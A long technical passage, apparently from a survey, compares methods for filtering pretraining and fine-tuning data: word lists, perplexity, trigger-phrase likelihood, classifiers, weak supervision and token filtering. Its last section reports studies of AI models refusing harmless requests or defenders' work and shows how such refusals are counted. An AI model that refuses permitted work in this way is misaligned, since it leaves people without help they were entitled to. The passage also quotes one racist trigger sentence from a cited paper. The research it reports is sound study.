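Slang and metaphor cause more misses. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, studied Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs. Some of the lyrics use slang such as "bellaqueo", which standard dictionaries leave out. A developer who knows the genre can add such a word to a blocklist, but this doesn't work for "que yo me sé tus poses favoritas" ("I know your favourite positions"), because every word in it is common in innocent text.

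Even a language model misclassified many of these songs. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model on 100 songs that an expert had labelled, corrected its early mistakes, and tested it on 30 new ones. It flagged none of the 15 acceptable songs but missed 4 of the 15 explicit ones. On another 50 songs, its labels matched the expert's only 59.2% of the time, compared with 55.1% for standard ChatGPT. The researchers didn't test a word list on the same songs, so the study shows why a list would miss some explicit lyrics but doesn't measure how many.

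### Perplexity under a model of adult text

A reference rule for sexual text can compare each page with a body of known adult text. One way to measure the similarity is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to the first word, p₂ the probability that it gives to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. Then

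perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The exponent averages over the words, so long and short texts are comparable. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step.

Developers usually train the model on good text, such as Wikipedia, and drop pages with high perplexity. The ROOTS developers did this as well as using their word lists. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, reversed the method. They trained the model only on adult pages and flagged pages with low perplexity. Here is how that works on two invented texts with invented probabilities:

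| Text | Probability of each word in turn | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Meet hot singles tonight | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 | 256^(1/4) = 4 |
| Prune old roses hard | 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/100 | 100,000,000^(1/4) = 100 |

Jansen and colleagues chose a cut-off of 13.51, at which the rule flags the first text and passes the second. It flags the dating advert, even though none of the four words is obscene, because adult pages often use them in that order.

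Jansen and colleagues chose this method after two others failed. They first trained classifiers on tweets that people had labelled as hate speech or bullying. These classifiers had F1 scores of around 90% on other tweets, but two of them flagged 75% and 79% of the pages in a gigabyte of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web pages, as harmful. Only 23 of those pages were tagged as harmful in OSCAR. The researchers next trained a classifier to tell OSCAR's adult pages from acceptable text from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles. It flagged 65% of the pages. All the adult examples were web pages and none of the acceptable ones came from a web crawl, so the classifier may have learned to recognise web pages in general.

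The perplexity rule gave far more believable results. Jansen and colleagues trained a simple model on 23,702 adult pages to predict each word from the few words before it. The rule reached an F1 score of 99% on a test set and flagged 1.01% of the gigabyte.

Jansen and colleagues also ran the rule on two files from OSCAR and compared the results with the existing adult tags. The rule flagged all 28 tagged pages in the first file, which had supplied some of the training pages, but only 4 of 31 (13% recall) in the second, which was not used to train the model. It also flagged 1,225 untagged pages in the second file. The researchers counted these as newly discovered harmful text, but they don't report having read them, so the rule's precision on new pages is unknown.

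They suggest that the model had learned only the kinds of adult text in its training files. The change in the best perplexity cut-off also suggests this. An earlier model, trained on 2,634 pages, worked best with a cut-off of 2,906. With nine times as many pages, the best cut-off dropped to 13.51. A perplexity that low is unusual for such a simple model on unfamiliar text, so many of the adult pages in the test set may have been near-copies of training pages, since spam sites reuse the same wording. If so, the rule was good at finding more copies of known adverts but poor at finding new adverts.

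### The likelihood of a trigger phrase

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model to measure how naturally a chosen sentence follows a document. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a language model on unfiltered web text. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters.
2. Write several trigger phrases, each a short statement of a view to remove. One of theirs was "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
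3. Take the opening of each document and add a trigger phrase to the end, keeping the total to 384 tokens.
4. Compute log p(t|d), the log-likelihood of trigger phrase t after document excerpt d. Repeat for every phrase.
5. Remove the document if its highest score exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of −4.0 removed 3.7% of the collection.

The sentence in step 2 is fairly likely to follow a page of white supremacist propaganda and very unlikely to follow a recipe. The document doesn't have to share any words with the trigger phrase, so the method can catch views that writers express politely or in code.

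Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample of documents by hand. Of the documents proposed for removal, 9.43% were harmful, compared with 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. The method therefore concentrated the harmful documents well, but more than nine in ten of the documents it proposed to remove were not harmful. Some of these (5.86% of all the documents proposed for removal) discussed a sensitive subject neutrally or argued against hateful views, and most of the rest were harmless. If the documents proposed for removal were the 10% with the highest scores, as Ngo and colleagues' description suggests, about 1.5% of all documents were harmful and the method caught about 61% of them.

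Ngo and colleagues didn't test the method on sexual text. Their phrases dealt with racism, aggressive nationalism and hate speech, and they had already removed explicit pages with a word list, which they had edited to stop flagging words such as "asian" and "canadian". A developer could write trigger phrases for pornography, but the method may not work well for this purpose. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the collection contained so much news. The method uses only the start of a document, so it would miss a story that becomes explicit halfway through. It also needs a fairly large model, since neither the 128-million-parameter version nor the 355-million-parameter version reliably found text related to the phrases.

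### Resemblance to good text

A developer without examples of adult text can instead collect good text and remove whatever differs from it. The developers of GPT-3 trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and used it to drop pages that were too different from these sources. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to and other users voted up at least three times. Filtering this way relies on good sources containing little harmful text, so that removing pages unlike them also removes harmful ones.

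Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested this assumption in *What Are They Filtering Out?* by running seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They looked only at text that names people they could find in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted those people into four groups by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table shows the lowest and highest removal rates among the four groups.

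| Filter | Mentions of people removed |
|---|---|
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% to 0.89% |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| HateBase (word list) | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Shutterstock (word list) | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 11.2% to 17.2% |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 33.1% to 44.6% |

The resemblance filters removed by far the most text, but they removed a smaller share of the harmful sentences than of the text overall. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences in the collection rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, which raised their share slightly.

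This is probably because the filters were measuring how fluent and well-formed the writing was. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained each filter to tell a good source from random web pages. Many of those pages are shop listings, menus and scraps of text, so fluency is the easiest way to tell the two apart. A filter that relies on it keeps an erotic story or a racist essay in good prose and removes a clumsy but harmless product description. Reddit users also vote for what interests them, which sometimes includes disreputable material.

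The 69.3% figure may overstate how much harmful text got through. Sentences counted as harmful because another filter had flagged them, and those filters make many mistakes. The most common match for the Shutterstock list in these samples was "dick", and since the text was chosen because it names people, some of those matches were probably the name Dick. A filter is right to keep such sentences. The comparison does show that a resemblance filter can't replace a filter that looks for sexual or hateful text.

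The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this gap comes from the list removing text that its users want removed, since the most common occupation among the Western women named in flagged sentences was pornographic actor. The resemblance filters instead removed more mentions of men than of women.

### What open developers do now

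Most developers who publish their methods no longer rely mainly on word lists, and many start by filtering pages by web address. Arnett and colleagues note that the developers of FineWeb, a large public training collection, and of Meta's Llama 3 dropped pages from sites on blacklists such as UT1, which sorts websites into categories like adult, gambling and malware. This takes very little computation, because the filter doesn't have to read the page, and it avoids penalising a medical site for its vocabulary. It can't catch explicit pages on sites that nobody has listed, or on general sites that host all kinds of writing.

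Other developers sort pages by topic. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes a classifier that assigned every web page to one of 24 topics, including "Adult Content". A second classifier scored each page's quality. The developers divided each topic into 20 quality levels, then chose how much to take from each of the 480 resulting groups. This method lets a developer reduce adult text to any chosen share and favour the better-written part of it, rather than keep or delete it all.

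Some developers still use word lists. *From Data to Device* (July 2026) describes a German-first language model small enough to run on a phone. Its developers used the UT1 blacklist to exclude adult sites, then removed profane text with rules and word lists. They ordered their filters to delete as much as possible early, so that later, slower steps had less to process. Lists are well suited to this early filtering. They are also useful for languages other than English, where a developer may have no trained classifier.

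It is hard to say how common keyword lists are among the largest commercial developers. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text. In its report on Gemini, Google said only that it removed harmful content "based on our policies".

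### Testing the case for crude lists

People usually defend a crude list by saying that it requires almost no resources and that the web is large enough to make up for whatever it deletes. C4's creator made a similar case to Orr, saying that building a dataset is "all a matter of cost-benefit".

Fast classifiers weaken the argument that keyword lists save computing time. Jansen and colleagues timed their methods on a gigabyte of web text. FastText, a lightweight classifier, took 44 seconds, and the perplexity rule took about 50. DistilBERT, a small neural network of the same general type as modern language models, took six and a half hours. At those speeds, a collection the size of C4 would take FastText about 9 hours, the perplexity rule about 10, and DistilBERT more than 200 days. So in 2022, computing time was a good reason to choose a list over DistilBERT on modest equipment, but a poor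 reason to avoid FastText. The FastText classifier that Jansen and colleagues trained flagged most of the web, which made its speed useless, but better training can fix that. The Olmo 3 developers trained a FastText model to imitate slower, more capable topic classifiers.

A ready-made list saves people's time, which C4's creators were short of. They could have edited the list a little and still saved much of that time, because pruning a list, as the ROOTS developers and Ngo and colleagues did, doesn't require anyone to read the web pages.

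The argument that the web is large enough to filter heavily is right about quantity. The baseline model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* was trained on about 34 billion tokens without repeating a page. C4 still had several times that much text after the list removed 42 billion tokens. Developers with smaller supplies have less to spare. Arnett and colleagues chose their filters partly to avoid losing text, because there is much less digitised historical writing in the public domain than text on the web.

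But collecting more pages can't correct for a filter that removes some kinds of text more often than others. The list removed pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English, and running it on more pages would reproduce that imbalance. If Google had instead deleted 7.6% of pages at random, every dialect would have kept its share of the collection. A larger crawl also contains more pages about sex education, but the rule removes those too.

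Filters that need more computing power are not necessarily fairer than simpler ones. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also tested three guardrails, which are language models that companies use to screen conversations for harmful content. The two students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guardrails flagged, a slightly higher share than for the simpler filters. Among sentences that at least one of the simpler filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrail Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters, flagged 68% and 44%.

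## Adding a classifier behind the word list

Keyword lists flag a lot of acceptable text because they ignore context. A classifier can use context, but running a good one over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute. In two-stage filtering, a list with high recall checks every document, and a classifier then reads only the flagged ones and decides which to remove.

The classifier receives only the documents that the list flags, so it can't correct the list's false negatives. If the list catches a share r₁ of the undesirable documents, and the classifier catches a share r₂ of the undesirable documents it receives, the whole filter has a recall of r₁ × r₂. Adding the classifier may lower recall, but it improves precision.

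In this invented example, 1% of 100,000 documents are undesirable. The word list flags 98% of the undesirable documents and 7.5% of the acceptable ones. A classifier is then run on the flagged documents and removes 90% of the undesirable ones and 5% of the acceptable ones.

| Filter | Undesirable documents removed | Acceptable documents removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 980 | 7,425 | 12% | 98% |
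| List, then classifier | 882 | 371 | 70% | 88% |

The classifier processes 8,405 documents instead of 100,000. The gain in precision depends on the classifier making different mistakes from the list. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the listed words would remove most of the same acceptable documents.

### How *Deep Ignorance* built its filter

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from research papers that experts had collected for WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The 24,453 target papers covered subjects that the model was not supposed to learn, which were a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Another 66,360 papers covered general biology. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then checked that each term, taken by itself, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers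 kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two sets, a threshold they chose by testing several values on separate labelled documents. This left 6,178 terms, any two of which were enough to flag a document.

The 40% condition is looser than it may sound. General papers outnumbered target papers by about three to one, so a term that barely qualified was about twice as common in target papers as in general ones. This helps explain why a word like "bioinformatics" qualified.

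The researchers built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 documents. Nearly all their expert labels were for scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture, a news article or an exam, so they had a smaller Llama model rewrite every target paper in each of those forms. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, since the classifier would have to classify documents like these. Many documents were too long for the classifier to process at once, so it scored them in chunks, and they removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

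### From 34.5 million documents to 3.9 million

The word list flagged 8.42% of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of all documents, or about 3.9 million. That is about one in nine of the flagged documents, so more than 30 million of them stayed in the training data.

Llama labelled a similar share of the flagged web documents, only 11%, as being on the target subjects. The two figures aren't independent, since the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels, but they suggest that the list's precision was near 11% on web text, compared with 44% on the test set.

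The base rate accounts for much of the difference. Target documents made up 10,809 of the 30,330 in the test set, or 36%. If the list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 11% of those were on target, it correctly flagged a little under 1% of the collection. With recall near 98%, target documents would make up about 1% of the collection.

Correcting for the base rate alone would underestimate the list's precision. The published figures imply that the list wrongly flagged about 69% of the acceptable test documents. At that false positive rate and a 1% base rate, precision would be 1.4%. But the acceptable test documents were unusually hard to classify, because they included thousands of biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. Most web pages have nothing to do with biology, and the list easily lets them through. To measure a list's precision on a real collection,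 a developer has to label a sample of the documents it flags there. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their complete filter's accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

### Where to set the threshold

For their main experiments, the researchers chose a much stricter threshold of 0.0105, which removes any document the classifier gives more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted, because they preferred losing good text to keeping bad text. They also trained on a smaller, higher-quality collection at the end of pretraining. In that collection, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents and the strict classifier removed 4.96%, so nearly half of the flagged documents were kept. The classifier still removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report about oil prices, and a programmer's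 question about protecting software from copying.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give a reason for such caution. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. They propose a method that tolerates missed documents better. Documents labelled undesirable update only a reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories also tended to update the reserved part, so zeroing it removed much of what the model had learned from them. In a test on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering but slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

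### What the classifier added to the results

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with different combinations of filters and tested them on biology questions from WMDP. Three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions from the multiple-choice test. A second test hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The table averages the scores from the two tests, on which guessing would score 25%. General ability is the average score on four standard tests. The classifier used the 0.0105 threshold.

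| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Target knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| list | list | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| list | list, then classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| list, then classifier | list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| list, then classifier | list | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Every filter removed most of the unfiltered model's above-chance knowledge. The word list alone removed slightly more than the other filters, but the difference was too small to mean much.

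The classifier appears to have preserved general ability, especially in the final stage, but the evidence is weak. Most of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without it, all five averages fall between 58.3% and 59.2%. LAMBADA scores also seem unstable, since the unfiltered baseline scored 47.1% in one of the paper's comparisons and 51.9% in another. When the researchers used the classifier in the final stage, they replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so those models were also trained on more science. The comparison didn't include the model filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed the fewest documents.

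The filtered models resisted relearning the removed information during 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of target papers. They resisted far more strongly than models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more susceptible to prompts containing harmful examples. They suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents but can pick up a rude or compliant manner from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective against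 broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

### Anthropic's comparison of filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled test documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model answered ordinary science questions to produce the harmless text, and a version trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful text.

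Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, had the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The method that used the least compute was a keyword rule that measured the density of dangerous named entities in a document. The researchers left it out of this test because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

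Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the small classifier read everything. The researchers then trained models on data filtered in three ways:

| Filter | A document is removed if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | the classifier flags it | chosen as the final filter |
| Small classifier plus entity list | either one flags it | no consistent improvement |
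| Small classifier, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both flag it | slightly higher scores on weapons questions |

They suspect that the entity list added little because the classifier already caught most of the documents it flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure is more surprising because it had won the earlier test. Its high F1 score on synthetic text was a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter. One possible reason is that real web documents differ from answers written by a language model. Another is that a written description can miss distinctions that a model learns from labelled examples. Also, for any given threshold, requiring a second model to agree before removing a document can only keep more documents in the training data, including harmful ones.

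The chosen filter reduced the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

These results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, because the two teams used their lists differently. O'Brien and colleagues used theirs to choose which documents to run the classifier on, while Chen and colleagues ran the classifier on every document and used the list to flag additional ones. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that a developer with enough computing power to classify every document gains little from adding a list. It doesn't show how well a list works for saving computing power.

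### When a list is still useful

In *Deep Ignorance*, running the classifier on only the pretraining documents that the word list flagged took about 0.22% as much computation as training the model. Running it on every document would have taken up to an estimated 12 times as much, or about 2.6%, though probably less because flagged documents tend to be long. The percentage also shrinks as models grow, since training a model ten times larger on the same text takes about ten times the computation, while filtering the text takes the same amount. Rewriting papers as lectures, articles and exams took more computation than any other part of the filter, and the word list did not reduce that work.

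A classifier that needs very little compute can also replace the word list. In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression to find medical text in a collection of 627 billion tokens. The model adds up a learned weight for each word, and it processed the whole collection in under 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimated that a small neural network would take about nine days, and they found that it gave no measurable gain in accuracy. The logistic regression kept about 4% of the collection, and Llama 3.1 70B then scored those documents for relevance, precision and safety.

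Training even a simple classifier requires labelled examples, and a word list helps to find them. In the *Deep Ignorance* sample of about 75,000 flagged web documents, Llama classified 8,538 as being on the target subjects. At a base rate of about 1%, a random sample of the same size would have contained roughly 750. But training only on flagged documents would leave out the kinds of undesirable text that the list misses.

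A list is also reasonable when there are too few labels to train anything better. The 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labelled were mostly articles about AI safety and web pages containing science-fiction terms. They were enough to check a list, but would have made a small and unrepresentative training set for a classifier.

### Letting several rules vote

A developer without labels can also write several imperfect rules and combine them. This approach is called weak supervision. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built a widely known system for it, which works in three steps:

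1. People who know the subject write labelling rules. Each rule votes for a label or abstains.
2. The system estimates how accurate each rule is from how often the rules agree, and combines their votes into a probability for each text.
3. A classifier trains on those probabilities and learns to label texts on which every rule abstains.

Abstaining suits keyword rules because finding a term is often stronger evidence than not finding it. "Free spins" is a good sign of a gambling advert, but many gambling adverts don't contain the phrase.

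*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a short formula for estimating the accuracy of three rules without knowing any correct labels. Suppose a developer wants to find gambling adverts in a large set of web pages. Rule A looks for listed words, rule B checks the web address, and rule C compares the page with known adverts. All three vote on every page.

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference (E) |
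|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

For each rule, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a rule that is always right. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the difference E for a pair equals the product of their a values. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and solving them for rule A gives

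a_A = √( E_AB × E_AC / E_BC ) = √( 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 ) = 0.8

Rule A's accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for rule B and 70% for rule C. The square root could be positive or negative, because three rules that were usually wrong could agree just as often. The method therefore has to assume that the rules are better than guessing on average.

The accuracies show how much to trust each combination of votes. The figures in this table apply when half of the pages are adverts and each rule is equally accurate on adverts and other pages.

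| Rules that vote "advert" | Majority vote | Probability of an advert |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | advert | 99% |
| A and B | advert | 94% |
| A and C | advert | 84% |
| B and C | advert | 51% |

A majority vote treats all four rows alike, but in the last row the two weaker rules have outvoted the best one, and the page is almost as likely to be acceptable as to be an advert. A classifier trained on the probabilities learns very little from such a page. The probabilities also depend on the base rate. If only 1% of pages were adverts, even a unanimous vote would mean a probability of 46%.

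The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the rules make errors independently. Suppose rules B and C both rely on the word "casino" and make many of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of pages instead of 62%. Their true accuracies and their agreement with rule A stay the same. The formula now estimates that rule B is 97% accurate and rule C 82%, and its estimate for rule A, still the best of the three, falls to 75%. This happens because the formula counts agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Snorkel is designed to detect such correlations and correct for them, while Fu and colleagues' method lets the developer specify which rules are related.

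Ratner and colleagues reported that estimating the rules' accuracies improved the final classifier's performance by 5.81% over counting all votes equally. Across their tests, the classifiers came within an average of 3.60% of those trained on large hand-labelled sets. They note that a simple majority vote sometimes works as well, for instance when the rules have similar accuracies. These results date from before language models could label text cheaply. A developer today might have a language model label a sample directly, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or count its label as one more vote.

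### Training a classifier on keyword labels

The simplest form of weak supervision uses a single keyword rule. Felipe and colleagues wanted to mark the documents about cancer in their medical collection. They chose 30,000 documents that contained at least one word from a list that included "tumor", "chemotherapy" and "leukemia", and 30,000 that contained none. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart.

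A classifier trained this way also learns which words tend to appear alongside the keywords, so it can find documents that the keywords miss. If pages that mention "chemotherapy" often also mention "oncologist" and "biopsy", the classifier gives those words more weight, and a page that contains only them can still score highly. Felipe and colleagues report that their classifier detected treatment protocols, rare tumours and indirect references such as genetic mutations. It labelled about 11 billion of the collection's 25.1 billion tokens as related to cancer.

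Their evidence for this is limited. They read the highest-ranked documents and found varied clinical language beyond the original keywords, but a document can have varied language and still contain the word "cancer". They don't say how many of those documents contained no keyword, or what share of all cancer documents the classifier found. A better test would be to label a random sample of documents without keywords and count how many of the cancer documents in it the classifier finds. Hiding the keywords during training would force the classifier to rely on the rest of the page.

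The labels are also flawed, because one passing mention of cancer makes a document positive. A page about sunscreen that mentions melanoma once gets the same label as a guide to treating melanoma.

### Labelling tokens instead of documents

One way to deal with mixed documents is to label each token. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while letting them learn related subjects such as biology. They tested loss masking, in which the model reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it, and removal, in which a placeholder also hides the token from the model.

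A keyword rule for labelling tokens would mark only the listed words. In "insert the catheter", it might mark "catheter" but not "insert the". It might also mark "virus" as medical in a sentence about computers. Rathi and Radford therefore took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. Claude models identified about 600 medical features. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all.

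Running this method on a full pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier on its labels. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words that determine a token's meaning may come after it. On web text, its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for documents.

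Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents, with less damage to ability in biology. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation spent on the model trained with token removal, or about 1/30 of the computation spent on the model trained with document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to medicine.

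When the researchers flipped some labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text, but this also reduced the models' general ability, and only larger models recovered most of it.

Token classifiers worked well even with rough training labels. Giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document produced a classifier that was only slightly worse. A token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels also outperformed its teacher, whereas document classifiers trained this way did worse than their teachers. A keyword rule might therefore be good enough to label the training data for a first token classifier, though Rathi and Radford used labels from language models and didn't test this.

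Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a smaller advantage for token filtering. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on filtered text, then measured how much medical text each needed to match an unfiltered model. Token-filtered models needed between 1.26 and 2.16 times as much as document-filtered ones. Token filtering also did more harm to general text prediction and to biology, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the two filters to have the same side effects. Neither filter was very hard to undo. The largest model recovered after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers with document filtering and 230,000 with token filtering.

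Recovery took much more training when they also used some of the documents that the filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. For the largest model, recovery took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as after document filtering alone.

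## Labelling model outputs by the phrases they contain

A word list can often be shorter for model outputs than for web pages, because the outputs in a fine-tuning set often come from a handful of models, and a model tends to repeat stock phrases. The pages in a web crawl were written by millions of people with different vocabularies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and studied how they refused. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, so a list of two or three apologetic words would have found most of those refusals.

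Stock phrases can also disappear. In models that the same two companies released by early 2026, only 0–4% of refusals contained an apology. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies intended this or it was a side effect of other training. Either way, a list built around "sorry" would have stopped working without anyone trying to evade it. If the labels feed back into training, they also directly reward the model for replacing the listed phrases with others.

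### Finding refusals

A refusal is usually undesirable if the request was harmless and desirable if it was dangerous. The list therefore only identifies refusals, and the label depends on the prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA language model, includes a simple case. NVIDIA used another model, Qwen2.5, to translate training conversations into five languages, and dropped the samples in which Qwen's output included a statement that it couldn't translate the text.

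Some lists apply only to the start of an output. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of unjustified refusals, converted each answer to lower case, removed any leading spaces, and checked whether it began with a listed sequence such as "i'm sorry", "i cannot" or "no,". Checking only the opening avoids labelling a helpful answer as a refusal because it later says, "I cannot recommend this paint for outdoor use." It also misses few refusals, since Li and colleagues found that only about 3% of them put an explanation before the first refusing phrase. But "no," is a risky entry because it also begins many good answers to yes-or-no questions.

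Other methods search the whole output for listed phrases. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses such a list to count refusals of harmless requests. The list includes "I cannot assist" and "against ethical guidelines", but also "legally", "creativity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee", the last presumably left over from an earlier model's refusals. A helpful answer about tenants' rights could easily contain "legally" and be counted as a refusal.

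Several teams have compared phrase lists with human labels. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). Pₒ is the share of outputs that get the same label from the phrase list and from people. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each label is used in the two sets of labels. If half of the outputs are labelled refusals in both sets, Pₑ is 0.5, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

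Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) labelled 7,040 responses to unsafe requests by hand for *SORRY-Bench* and used 4,400 of them to test automatic judges. Half of the responses were to reworded requests, including some in slang, in cipher or in other languages. The human labels depended on substance, so a response that began "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" but then helped counted as help, and one that began "Sure" but gave nothing useful counted as a refusal.

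Three papers make similar comparisons on other outputs. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) concerns requests to design toxic proteins, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) concerns requests from people who defend computer systems. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

| Study | Kappa of phrase list | Kappa of model judge |
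|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.81 (fine-tuned Mistral 7B) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | 0.80 (the same fine-tuned model) |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 0.60 | – |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 (WildGuard) |

The model judge did better in every direct comparison. The lists' scores differ partly because some tests were harder than others. WildGuard, a classifier that also detects refusals, had a kappa of 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.61 on Xie and colleagues' responses, many of which were garbled or in other languages. The XSTest comparison also left out responses on which the human labellers disagreed, which made it easier for both methods.

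Phrase lists can undercount or overcount refusals. The 31-phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a precision of 93.0% but a recall of only 56.4% at detecting refusals. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* labelled 50.0% of 200 responses as refusals, more than the human labellers did. Those patterns covered ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse as well as statements of inability, and a helpful answer about computer security may well include a warning. A developer who knows only the refusal rate measured with a phrase list can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower.

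Low recall matters if the developer wants to delete refusals from a fine-tuning set. Suppose the set contains 5,000 refusals. A list with a recall of 56.4% finds 2,820 of them and leaves 2,180. None of those 2,180 contains a listed phrase, so every refusal left in the training data uses wording that the list can't detect.

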